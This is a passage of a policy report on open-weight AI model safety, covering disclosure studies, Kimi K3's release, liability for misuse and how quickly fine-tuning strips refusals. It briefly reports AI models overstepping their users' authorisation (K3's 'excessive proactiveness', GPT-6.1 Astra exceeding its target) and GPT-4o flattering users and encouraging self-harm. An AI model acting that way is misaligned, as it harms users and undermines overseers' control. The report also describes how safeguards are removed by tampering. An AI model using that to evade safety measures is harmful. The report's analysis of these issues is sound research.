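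| What can it do after finding a fault? | Publish a corrected version and warn people. Copies that people already have stay as they are. | Change the filters or the model for everyone, block accounts, or withdraw the model. |

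## Whether safety should have the same priority as performance

A typical open-weight release comes with a long table of results on coding, mathematics and general knowledge, but few or no safety results. People who object to this imbalance often say that safety should have the same priority as performance. They can mean at least four things by this, some much easier for outsiders to check than others.

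| What "the same priority" can mean | What outsiders can measure |
|---|---|
| The developer puts as much staff time and computing into safety as into performance. | Almost nothing, because developers rarely publish either amount. |
| A failed safety test stops a release. | Only the cases that become public. If the developer wrote down its threshold beforehand, outsiders can also compare its conduct with the rule. |
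| The developer publishes safety results beside its capability results. | Nearly all of it, by reading the documents. |
| Leaderboards and downloads favour safer models. | Part of it. Rankings and download counts are public, but people disagree about which model is safer. |

Equal effort is the hardest to check. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers often omit from model cards how much training data they filtered for safety and how much computing the filtering took. Counting staff hours would be difficult even inside a company, because some work serves both safety and performance. Training a model to follow instructions exactly, for example, makes it more useful and also less likely to do something nobody asked for.

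Equal effort is also a doubtful goal. Casper and colleagues cite one of the few known figures for the computing that a safety method needs. Filtering dangerous material out of training data took less than 1 per cent of the computing later used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. A developer required to spend as much on safety as on training could easily run out of safety work worth doing.

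Stopping a release when a model fails a safety test would treat safety more like performance, since a company is unlikely to launch a flagship that performs worse than the old one. OpenAI acted this way when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But nobody can count how often developers quietly drop dangerous models, because from outside they look the same as developers that never built one.

### Arguments for equal priority

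If a model is bad at mathematics, its developer can publish a better version, and most users will switch to it. But someone who uses a model to help with fraud has no reason to switch to a version that refuses. Unlike most performance faults, a safety fault in published weights can therefore remain a problem after the developer releases a corrected version.

Casper and colleagues give two examples from 2025. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April, outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

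This is a good reason to test a model before release and to stop the release if the results are bad. It doesn't show how many people should work on safety, and it matters less for a small model that adds nothing to what others have already published.

Another argument for giving safety the same priority is that people build on open models. A company that adapts one for customer service inherits any safety problems the original developer missed, and it may have nobody qualified to find them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers often train one model on text or judgements produced by another and rarely disclose this in any standard way. A company that adapts such a model can't tell whether the model's refusals and biases came from the developer it chose or from some earlier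 model.

However, a good safety result for the original model doesn't guarantee that modified versions are safe. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. In the "safety card" they propose for open-weight models, Chae and colleagues warn that the results apply only to the release tested, and they ask anyone who modifies the model to test it again. People who build on a model probably benefit most from a clear account of what the developer tested and how, because they can repeat those tests on their own version.

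A third argument concerns competition. Developers advertise how their models rank in coding and reasoning, and an extra month spent on safety does not improve that rank. Casper and colleagues say that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models, and that the work is also risky for researchers because even a successful safeguard can withstand only limited tampering. Chae and colleagues suggest verification badges, leaderboards that include safety, and more prominent listings on hosting sites for well-documented models.

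Rewarding a safety score will lead developers to train for it. Researchers call the result "safetywashing" when it makes a model look safer without making it much safer. Capability rankings encourage the same behaviour, but users who choose a model for its inflated coding score will soon notice that it writes bad code. An inflated safety score can go unnoticed until somebody tries to do harm with the model, and that person won't report the flaw. A safety leaderboard would need outside testers and questions that developers haven't seen, which would make it expensive to run.

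### Arguments against

#### Cost

The most common practical objection is that small teams can't afford the work. They can't afford the larger studies, such as OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous, but shared tools help somewhat. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research group FAR.AI, published free software that tests a model with and without its safeguards. It handles models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A university might be able to rent such a machine, but a hobbyist probably couldn't.

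Reporting takes much less work than testing. A student who has done no safety tests can say so in one sentence, which is useful to anyone thinking of letting children use the model. The safety card has a space for developers to list what they have not evaluated.

Chae and colleagues also consider the objection that compulsory disclosure tends to fail. Research on nutrition labels and privacy notices has found that they often don't inform people, and that they impose costs and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards have technically capable readers. That is fair for a company's engineers but less so for the many hobbyists who download models. The proposed card also has nine parts and dozens of boxes, which is long enough that some developers would fill it in carelessly.

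#### Usefulness

Refusals make a model less useful when they block honest work. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Its model card compares it with closed models on Moonshot's own test of 80 coding tasks, some of which involved cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and handed 13 to an older Claude model, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.

On another programming benchmark, SWE-Marathon, Fable 5 handed 35 per cent of the tasks to an older model. It scored 35 against K3's 42, though according to the card the substitutions may have lowered its score. Even with its safeguards, Fable 5 beat K3 on Moonshot's own test by 76.9 to 72.9. But a company that chooses a model from such a table could easily pick the one with fewer safeguards without meaning to.

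This is a good objection to clumsy refusals but not to testing, because a developer can measure how much help a model gives with weapons without changing the model. Developers can also measure mistaken refusals, as Thinking Machines did when it included innocent prompts in its tests of Inkling. Refusing an innocent prompt counts as a fault, so the developer can't improve its score by making the model refuse everything.

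#### Removable safeguards

If anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, months of work on those refusals give little protection against a determined attacker. Dombrowski and colleagues studied models of different sizes from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. With safeguards in place, most looked about equally harmless regardless of size. After the researchers removed the safeguards, the larger models were more dangerous because they contained more knowledge.

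Because users can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, an open developer should give more weight than a closed developer to the information the model contains and to how altered versions behave. Refusals are still worth having because ordinary users, such as a teenager who talks to a chatbot about self-harm, will not retrain the model first.

#### The lack of a single score

Safety covers many unrelated things. The American standards institute NIST lists 12 kinds of risk from generative AI, from help with weapons to invasion of privacy, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Dombrowski and colleagues measured part of the problem with a single number, the share of technical questions a model answers correctly multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. A model that gets 85 per cent of the questions right scores about 0.04 if it agrees to 5 per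 cent of the requests and 0.81 if it agrees to 95 per cent. The number is easy to understand, but they call it only a proxy, and it covers just biology, chemistry and hacking.

Performance, like safety, has no single score. The Kimi K3 card lists 45 benchmarks, and nobody treats the lack of an overall score as a reason to publish none of them. A stronger objection to publishing safety scores is that people disagree about refusals, whereas everyone agrees that a higher mathematics score is better. Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models, would regard a perfect refusal score as a defect. Far more people agree that models should not help with biological weapons, so developers could start there and report each kind of harm separately.

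These objections are strongest against equal spending and a single safety ranking. They do little to weaken the idea that a developer should publish its safety results beside its capability results, and disclose if it ran no safety tests. They are also compatible with a rule that a dangerous finding stops a release, provided the developer has tested for the danger.

### What technical reports mention

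Casper and colleagues looked at what popular developers had said about safeguards. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of 15 October 2025, that had released a general-purpose text model that year. They chose each organisation's most downloaded model, treating families with a shared report as one. They added six image and video models that earlier research had linked to deepfakes. (The text of the paper counts five of these, but its table lists six.)

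They then checked the technical reports and model cards for mentions of five kinds of safeguard that are particularly important for open weights. For each one, they recorded whether it was not mentioned or was covered in one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a section or separate paper.

| Safeguard | Text models that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
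| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing versions altered by tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Methods for tracing copies and variants | 0 | 0 |

(Tampering means changing a model, usually by fine-tuning, to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities.)

The documents for the 16 models contained nine mentions of the five safeguards, out of a possible 80. IBM gave data selection its own section in the Granite 3.3 report. OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph about it, and Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only text model with tampering tests. The reports on DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and an academic group's LLaDA-8B mentioned none of the five safeguards.

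An organisation's size doesn't explain the pattern well. An academic group has an excuse for not running expensive tests, but LG is a large company, and any organisation that can write a technical report can include a paragraph about training data.

There are good reasons not to read the table as a ranking. Casper and colleagues measured how much information the documents contained, not whether the safeguards worked. Some of the passages they counted under training data describe later safety training, which does less to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They also excluded safeguards that closed developers use too, such as ordinary refusal training and filters, so Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia got no credit for publishing separate models that screen text for harmful content.

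The review by Dombrowski and colleagues from July 2025 fills part of that gap because it covers ordinary safety tests. It found little in the public disclosures of three major open-weight developers:

- Meta said it had assessed whether its Llama models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not report its methods or results.
- Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a short evaluation showing that the model seldom complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography or privacy.
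- DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models.

As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested a model with its safeguards removed. The later count covered different safeguards from their review but reached a similar result, so its narrow scope can't be the whole reason it found so little.

### What 500 model cards contain

Chae and colleagues examined many more models in less detail. They took the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched their model cards for words connected with NIST's 12 kinds of risk.

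Nearly all the models (498) had a card of some kind. About three-quarters (376) had safety-specific fields, and 106 had an acceptable use policy. Words from the information security list appeared in 288 cards, words about dangerous weapons in 256, and words about harmful bias in 183.

These counts probably overstate how much the cards discuss safety. The search list for weapons includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praises a model's coding capabilities could count as mentioning weapons. The information security list includes "availability", and the environmental harm list includes "environment", which programmers often use for the software a model runs in. A word search also can't distinguish a careful test from a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", and Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only such warnings. These warnings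 are of little use to readers without the test method and the failures observed.

The differences between developers are more informative, because the researchers used the same loose search for all of them. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of the words, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained fewer. Cards from the same developer also tended to have similar wording overall, apparently because each company repeats its own documentation habits from one model to the next.

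Download counts accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in safety words between model cards, whichever formula the researchers fitted. Well-known models from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI appeared both among the cards with few safety words and among those with many.

This study is the best available evidence on whether safer models get more downloads, and it suggests that models with better safety documentation don't. But all 500 models were already popular, so the study can't show whether a thin model card keeps an unknown model from becoming popular. A fuller card also doesn't make a model safer, so users might favour safer models for reasons that a word search would miss.

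The law doesn't require most developers to do more. Chae and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build on those models, but exempts free and open-source models unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier models covers large developers with training runs above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million, so it leaves out most open-weight models.

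### Ratings of closed laboratories

Closed laboratories usually publish more, but outside graders have not given them high grades either. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade developers for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range.

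The three best grades went to companies that keep their strongest models private. But xAI also sold access to closed models and was graded similarly to the open-weight developers, so keeping weights private doesn't by itself lead to good safety practice. OpenAI published the most thorough tampering study in Casper's sample, which suggests that a company's habits matter more than whether a given model is open.

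The grades aren't directly comparable to the studies of reports and cards, because they cover a company's governance and its plans for controlling very powerful AI as well as what it publishes. They also predate the 2026 releases.

### Kimi K3 and two other releases of 2026

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The launch post, Kimi (2026), has 35 rows of results on coding, office work, reasoning and vision, none from a safety benchmark. The model card that followed has 45 benchmarks and no safety section. It includes refusal counts for one coding test, but only for rival models, to help readers interpret those models' scores.

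The launch post's list of limitations contains the nearest thing to a safety finding. Under "Excessive proactiveness", Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. It advises users who need the model to stay within firm limits to write them into its instructions.

The safety results for Inkling, released a day before K3, and for the closed model GPT-6 Astra make a useful comparison.

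| Kind of result | Kimi K3 (launch post and model card) | Inkling | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to help with weapons or hacking | None | Tests by the company and FAR.AI | Tests against the company's written thresholds |
| Doing things nobody authorised | A warning, with no measurements | Outside tests for scheming and sabotage | Went beyond its target in none of the test cases, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards |
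| Harmful requests | None for K3 itself | Tests in 17 languages, including innocent prompts that look harmful | The company says it trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably |
| Altered versions | None | Tests of the worst case | Not applicable while the weights stay private |

A developer can publish weights and still report several kinds of safety test, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, although its detailed account appeared about two weeks after the weights. Moonshot, which is not a small volunteer group, had the time and computing power to run most of the 45 capability benchmarks on K3's card itself, though it took some of the scores from outside evaluators.

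K3's proactiveness and the fault that made OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also look related, since both involve a model doing more than its user has authorised. OpenAI treated this as a safety problem that could stop a release, while K3's developer described it as something for customers to manage through better instructions. K3's fault may be much milder, but the post includes no measurements that would show whether it is.

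#### Results from outsiders

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI, supplied some of the missing results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. The institutes tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

K3 reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target, so a real company would be harder to break into. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

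Buyers could learn K3's score on editing spreadsheets from Moonshot's launch post, but nothing about its ability to attack a network. The institutes' results were less worrying than they might have been, since K3 was clearly behind the leading closed models. Moonshot could have published a similar finding itself and used it to defend the release.

On 10 August, Agarwal (2026) reported a wider set of tests in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, including honesty, resistance to jailbreaks and knowledge that could help with weapons. He tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on, and, because the weights were public, through another host that ran them without a filter. But he turned on the model's reasoning in only one setup, so a difference between the results wouldn't show what the filter contributed.

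#### What silence can mean

None of this shows that Moonshot did no safety testing. Casper and colleagues say that "no mention" in their table does not mean a developer did nothing. They offer three explanations for the gaps, and a report would look the same under each: developers may not be using these safeguards, they may be using them without writing about them, or the methods may not yet be good enough to use.

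Some developers do work that they don't describe. Meta said it had tested whether Llama could help with weapons but gave no results. Withholding results can be reasonable, because a detailed account of which questions a model answered well could guide someone who wants to misuse it. Dombrowski and colleagues published their dangerous questions without answers for the same reason. A less respectable motive is to avoid criticism for bad results, since developers usually aren't criticized for leaving results out.

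Public weights let outsiders run some of the missing tests, as Agarwal did with K3. But outsiders can't learn from the weights how the developer selected its data, which versions it abandoned, or whether anyone on staff had the authority to stop the release. NVIDIA's page for K3 lists the size of the training data and Moonshot's collection method as undisclosed.

A developer's silence about safety doesn't necessarily mean its results are bad. Developers would have a reason to publish good results if doing so won customers, but the study of 500 model cards found no sign that fuller safety documentation goes with more downloads. A developer with excellent results may therefore have little to gain from publishing them.

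## Who is responsible for what others do with a released model

When a developer publishes a model without safety results, the people who adapt, host or use it may discover its dangers only after someone gets hurt. Suppose a company publishes a model that edits photographs. A hobbyist trains it to remove clothing, a website hosts his version, and a man uses it on a picture of a colleague. The colleague could reasonably blame the company, the hobbyist, the website or the man who used it.

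Responsibility can mean moral blame, a duty to prevent the harm, or a legal obligation to pay for it, and these can fall on different parties. The colleague may think that only the man behaved cruelly and still think that the website should have removed the file.

### The developer, the modifier, the platform and the user

The original developer knows the model best and is the only party that can act before anyone else has a copy. That is a good reason to expect a company like OpenAI or Moonshot to test its models. But a rule that applies only to original developers can't be enforced when nobody knows who the developer is. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) recount in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* that an anonymous Reddit user posted the first widely available face-swapping algorithm, which became the basis of many open-source projects.

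People who modify a model often have a more specific use in mind than its developer did. Someone who trains an image model to reproduce one real woman's face, then offers the model for sale to strangers, can't plausibly say the tool is for general use. But people can also make a model more dangerous without meaning to. A teacher who fine-tunes a model to mark homework could weaken some of its refusals and never notice.

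A hosting platform can make a harmful file much harder to find. As a company, it is also easier to reach than contributors to open-source projects, who may be anonymous or leave. However, removing a file can backfire. One developer Widder's team interviewed recalled that when GitHub took down a project used by music pirates, copies of the code spread widely.

The free-software tradition holds the user responsible, as Hartford did when he compared a model to his knife. Widder explained the reasoning in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022). The Free Software Foundation argues that a licence should not forbid even torture, because nobody could enforce the ban. Even if such bans were enforceable, one programmer might forbid use in war and another might forbid use in meat production. Users would find it practically impossible to obey everyone's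 terms and would turn to proprietary software instead.

This reasoning assumes that the user chose the harm. Unlike a knife, a model can do things its user did not choose. Kimi K3 tends to go beyond unclear instructions, so it could delete a stranger's files while trying to fix a small problem. The user would have chosen to run the model but not to delete the files.

The most defensible answer is to divide responsibility, so that each party answers for what it could foresee and prevent with reasonable effort. Widder and colleagues distinguish between harms that come from how programmers build a system and harms that come from how people use it. Open-source projects deal well with badly built software because anyone can read the code and report a fault, but they have far fewer ways to discourage misuse.

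Dividing responsibility can also leave everyone waiting for someone else to act. One leader of the deepfake project sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using his software to make pornography. He could have banned them from the project's forums, and he accepted that one could argue he should. But he needed the reports to fix bugs, so he tried not to read the parts that revealed this. His share of the responsibility was small and easy to neglect, and everyone else's may be too.

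### What researchers believed in 2019 and 2022

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 completed at least part of the survey. The answers date from September and October 2019, when OpenAI was still holding back the largest version of GPT-2.

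Twenty per cent of respondents strongly agreed, and 39 per cent somewhat agreed, that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing before they publish. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or thought it deserved higher priority, were more likely to agree.

Each respondent also rated how openly researchers should share three of seven parts of a research project, on a six-step scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Eighty-four per cent chose the top step for a general description of the methods, compared with 22 per cent for the trained model. On average, respondents said researchers should be encouraged to share models, code and training data. Academics and people in industry did not differ significantly.

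The 22 per cent figure weakens the claim that machine-learning researchers have always expected each other to publish weights. But it doesn't show that the other 78 per cent wanted to withhold them, since most of the lower steps still indicated support for sharing.

Zhang and colleagues asked about military work, which is the closest their reported questions come to asking who should answer for misuse. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Many respondents evidently thought that a researcher shares responsibility for a use that is obvious from the start. Responsibility is harder to judge for a general-purpose model, because it has thousands of possible uses.

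*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that developers act unethically when they make and publish a system that "can easily be used in harmful ways". Women agreed much more often than men, by 74 per cent to 53. Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and the average guess was 57 per cent, close to the actual result.

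Solaiman later cited the survey as showing that about half of researchers held professionals responsible. Both that figure and the 59 per cent are defensible, because the 59 per cent excludes respondents who refused to take a side, who were less than a fifth of the total on every question.

Only 41 per cent agreed that governments should regulate the development and use of language systems. Some respondents must therefore have thought it was wrong to release an easily misused system but not wanted the state to regulate it. They may have preferred to rely on norms, although the survey had no question about this. Most respondents were academics, and 37 per cent had heard about the survey on Twitter. The statement about easily misused systems was also vague, so one person may have pictured a face-swapping program and another a general chatbot.

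Both surveys predate ChatGPT and downloadable models that can attack a network. They are useful as a record of what the field thought when its release norms were forming, but they are poor evidence of what practitioners think now.

### Why deepfake developers thought controls were futile

Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven people, all men, who built, moderated or used an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The researchers chose this project because its leaders had taken a public position on ethics. The leaders said they wanted the program used for art, satire and learning about AI, and that they would not support pornography made without consent.

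The leaders had discussed building in a filter against pornography, or a watermark to mark videos as fake. They decided against restrictions, and people in the project gave several reasons why these would not work:

- Anyone could delete the restriction, because the source code was public.
- Annoyed users would fork the project, which means copying the code and developing it separately. They would then belong to a community with no ethical rules or moderators.
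- Other face-swapping programs existed, so stopping work on this one would only cause a delay.
- Commercial apps can check photographs because they process them on their own servers, but this program ran on users' computers.

Some also objected on principle that forcing restrictions on people would mean invading their machines. Others compared the program to paint or Photoshop, and said nobody blames the makers of those for an offensive picture. One man argued that more deepfakes would reduce the harm by teaching people not to believe every video they see.

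The point about forks is good, since a filter that drives people to a worse community does harm. But the other practical reasons show only that a control can't stop everyone. One participant thought a built-in restriction could stop many people, because those who want to make this kind of pornography are usually not interested in how the software works. A skilled programmer could remove the restriction, but most of these people could not. Nobody in the project had tested either prediction.

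To limit misuse, the project's leaders relied on refusing to help. They banned people who asked for advice on making pornography, and immediately banned anyone who discussed it on the project's chat server. This made misuse less convenient for beginners, who needed a lot of technical support. It did nothing to stop people who already knew how to use the program or who kept quiet about their purpose.

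The leaders acted partly out of conscience and partly under pressure from platforms. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord had banned some of its members. The leaders wrote their public statements partly in response, and adopted a code of conduct because GitHub required one before it would remove the login page. A platform can therefore change how a project behaves without deleting its code. But one leader complained that a rival project, whose GitHub page linked to a pornographic website, had apparently faced no such restrictions.

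The eleven volunteers all came from one project, so they can't represent open-source developers in general. That project was chosen for its interest in ethics and probably did more in this area than most.

### What platforms remove and leave up

Hugging Face has removed models in well-known cases, such as GPT-4chan and the leaked copies of Llama, but its everyday enforcement looks much weaker. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a study by the European non-profit AI Forensics of the site's Spaces, which are pages where visitors can run a model without downloading it. The group tested the most popular image-editing Spaces as of 25 June 2026 by prompting each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven of the top nine did so.

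AI Forensics then set up a decoy Space that looked like an image editor but only recorded what people asked for. It received 1,081 requests within a week, and 73 per cent were sexual, although nothing on the page advertised adult use. Nearly all the people in the uploaded pictures were women, and 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests targeted a minor. One decoy can't show what visitors to other Spaces want, but it does show that some people try to use image editors this way.

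Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual images made without consent, but only 3 per cent of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited checked their output at all. Spaces run in Hugging Face's cloud, so the company could require a filter or shut a Space down, much as a closed laboratory can with its own service. The usual excuse for open weights, that nobody can control a copy on someone else's computer, therefore doesn't apply to Spaces, and Hugging Face has a stronger duty to police them than to police the files people download.

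Civitai, an online marketplace for AI-generated images and the tools to make them, has stricter rules on paper. It already banned deepfake pornography of real people, and in May 2025 extended the ban to all deepfakes of them. Around the same time, its payment processor suspended service over non-consensual content, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*. The timing suggests that a payment company can influence release norms too, although it doesn't prove that the processor caused the new rule.

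Before the wider ban, researchers at Stanford and Indiana universities studied Civitai's "bounties", which are users' requests for content. Most of the requests, and 86 per cent of those for deepfakes, were for LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an image model something it did not learn in training. A LoRA lets its owner make any number of new pictures, so removing individual images from the site would have left most of the problem in place. Biometric Update notes that deepfake requests, and the files people had supplied in response, were still on the site after the ban.

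#### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models, for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would keep supporting models from every developer and wouldn't require anyone to use Nvidia's chips (The Indian Express, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). These promises don't cover which files the site will remove.

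*It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation on the site. A richer owner could pay for filters on Spaces. But by Huang's account, Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so it would be setting the rules for its rivals' models as well as its own. People could suspect it of using strict rules to hurt competitors or loose ones to sell more chips.

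Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would let it control a key distribution point for AI and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

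### How European law divides the duty

The EU AI Act gives most duties to the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. Its exemption for open-source models also means their developers don't have to prepare the documentation that other providers prepare for regulators, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The developer of a model with systemic risk is not exempt and must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

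A person who modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, the rule of thumb for general-purpose models is that the modifier becomes a provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier is then responsible only for the modification.

Removing a large model's refusals takes far less computing than the threshold, so someone who publishes an uncensored version will usually stay below it, even though the change may matter more for safety than a compute-intensive effort to teach the model Finnish. The threshold spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

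The Act uses a different test for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that turns a general model into such a system takes on the provider's duties, no matter how little computing it used. This division is sensible because the original developer can't know that a customer will use its model to reject people for jobs.

Two bans in the EU AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. They target companies that build tools for making sexual fakes of real people, according to *EU AI Act Deepfakes* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software. CaraComp found no sign that the bans require anyone to delete images already online. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, so publishing the code is unlikely to protect the maker of such a tool. A general image editor that undresses people when asked, like most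 of those AI Forensics tested, is a harder case because its developer may never have intended that use.

### American proposals in late 2026

In the United States, Congress was still arguing about how to divide this responsibility in December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would regulate how the largest companies build models. For three years, states would be barred from regulating how developers build AI, but they could still regulate how people use it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan, hire independent auditors every six months, and disclose their risk assessments before each release. They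 could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would place the heaviest duties on companies that train frontier models and the lightest on companies that only use other developers' tools. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and publishes the modified model fits neither description well.

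The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July, would be especially hard on open weights because it would require large developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that it would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A closed laboratory can switch off its servers, but Meta could not shut down every copy of Llama. Unless the requirement applied only to copies the developer controls, a covered company could not publish the weights of a covered model without risking that penalty.

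Other lawmakers want to rely on lawsuits. On 30 September, senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models, arguing that companies would then do more to prevent harm (Grande (2026), in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In March, however, the White House had warned against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, in advice to Congress on protecting children quoted by the newsletter writer treeofwoe (2026), in *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II*.

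Liability would affect open and closed developers differently. A closed laboratory can limit its exposure by blocking a suspicious customer, while a developer of open weights would remain exposed to liability for what any downloader does, for as long as copies exist. A university might stop publishing models if the law made developers pay for all misuse. If developers had to pay only when they had skipped reasonable tests, they could keep publishing and would have a good reason to test.

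The Manhattan Institute suggests a reward instead. Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the proposal, they would get this protection if they promised to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The laboratory would then share the decision to release with an outside evaluator.

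Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand safety incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. California, New York and Illinois, which have their own frontier safety laws, could then keep any stricter rules, and a developer releasing weights nationwide would have to meet the strictest of them.

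## Whether safeguards and public scrutiny work once weights are public

A law that holds developers liable only when they have skipped reasonable precautions is based on the assumption that some precautions still work after anyone can download the model. Supporters of open release assume that outsiders who examine a public model will find its faults and that somebody will fix them. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check both assumptions, though much of it came from small models, simulated attacks and single incidents.

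### How long refusals last

Most safeguards in an open-weight model are refusals that the developer added late in training, and they are easy to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier research and found that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo even methods designed to resist tampering. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and training a model from scratch can take more than 100,000.) Refusal training mostly changes whether the model answers and leaves its knowledge in place.

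Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult. Modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. If a model never learned how to do something, removing its refusals won't help an attacker much.

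In an experiment on biology, O'Brien's team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch. They trained some on all the data and others on data without documents on subjects that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The filter had two stages. The researchers first drew up a list of keywords from about 24,000 specialist papers and checked every training document against it. More than 90 per cent of documents passed. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then judged the rest. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training data.

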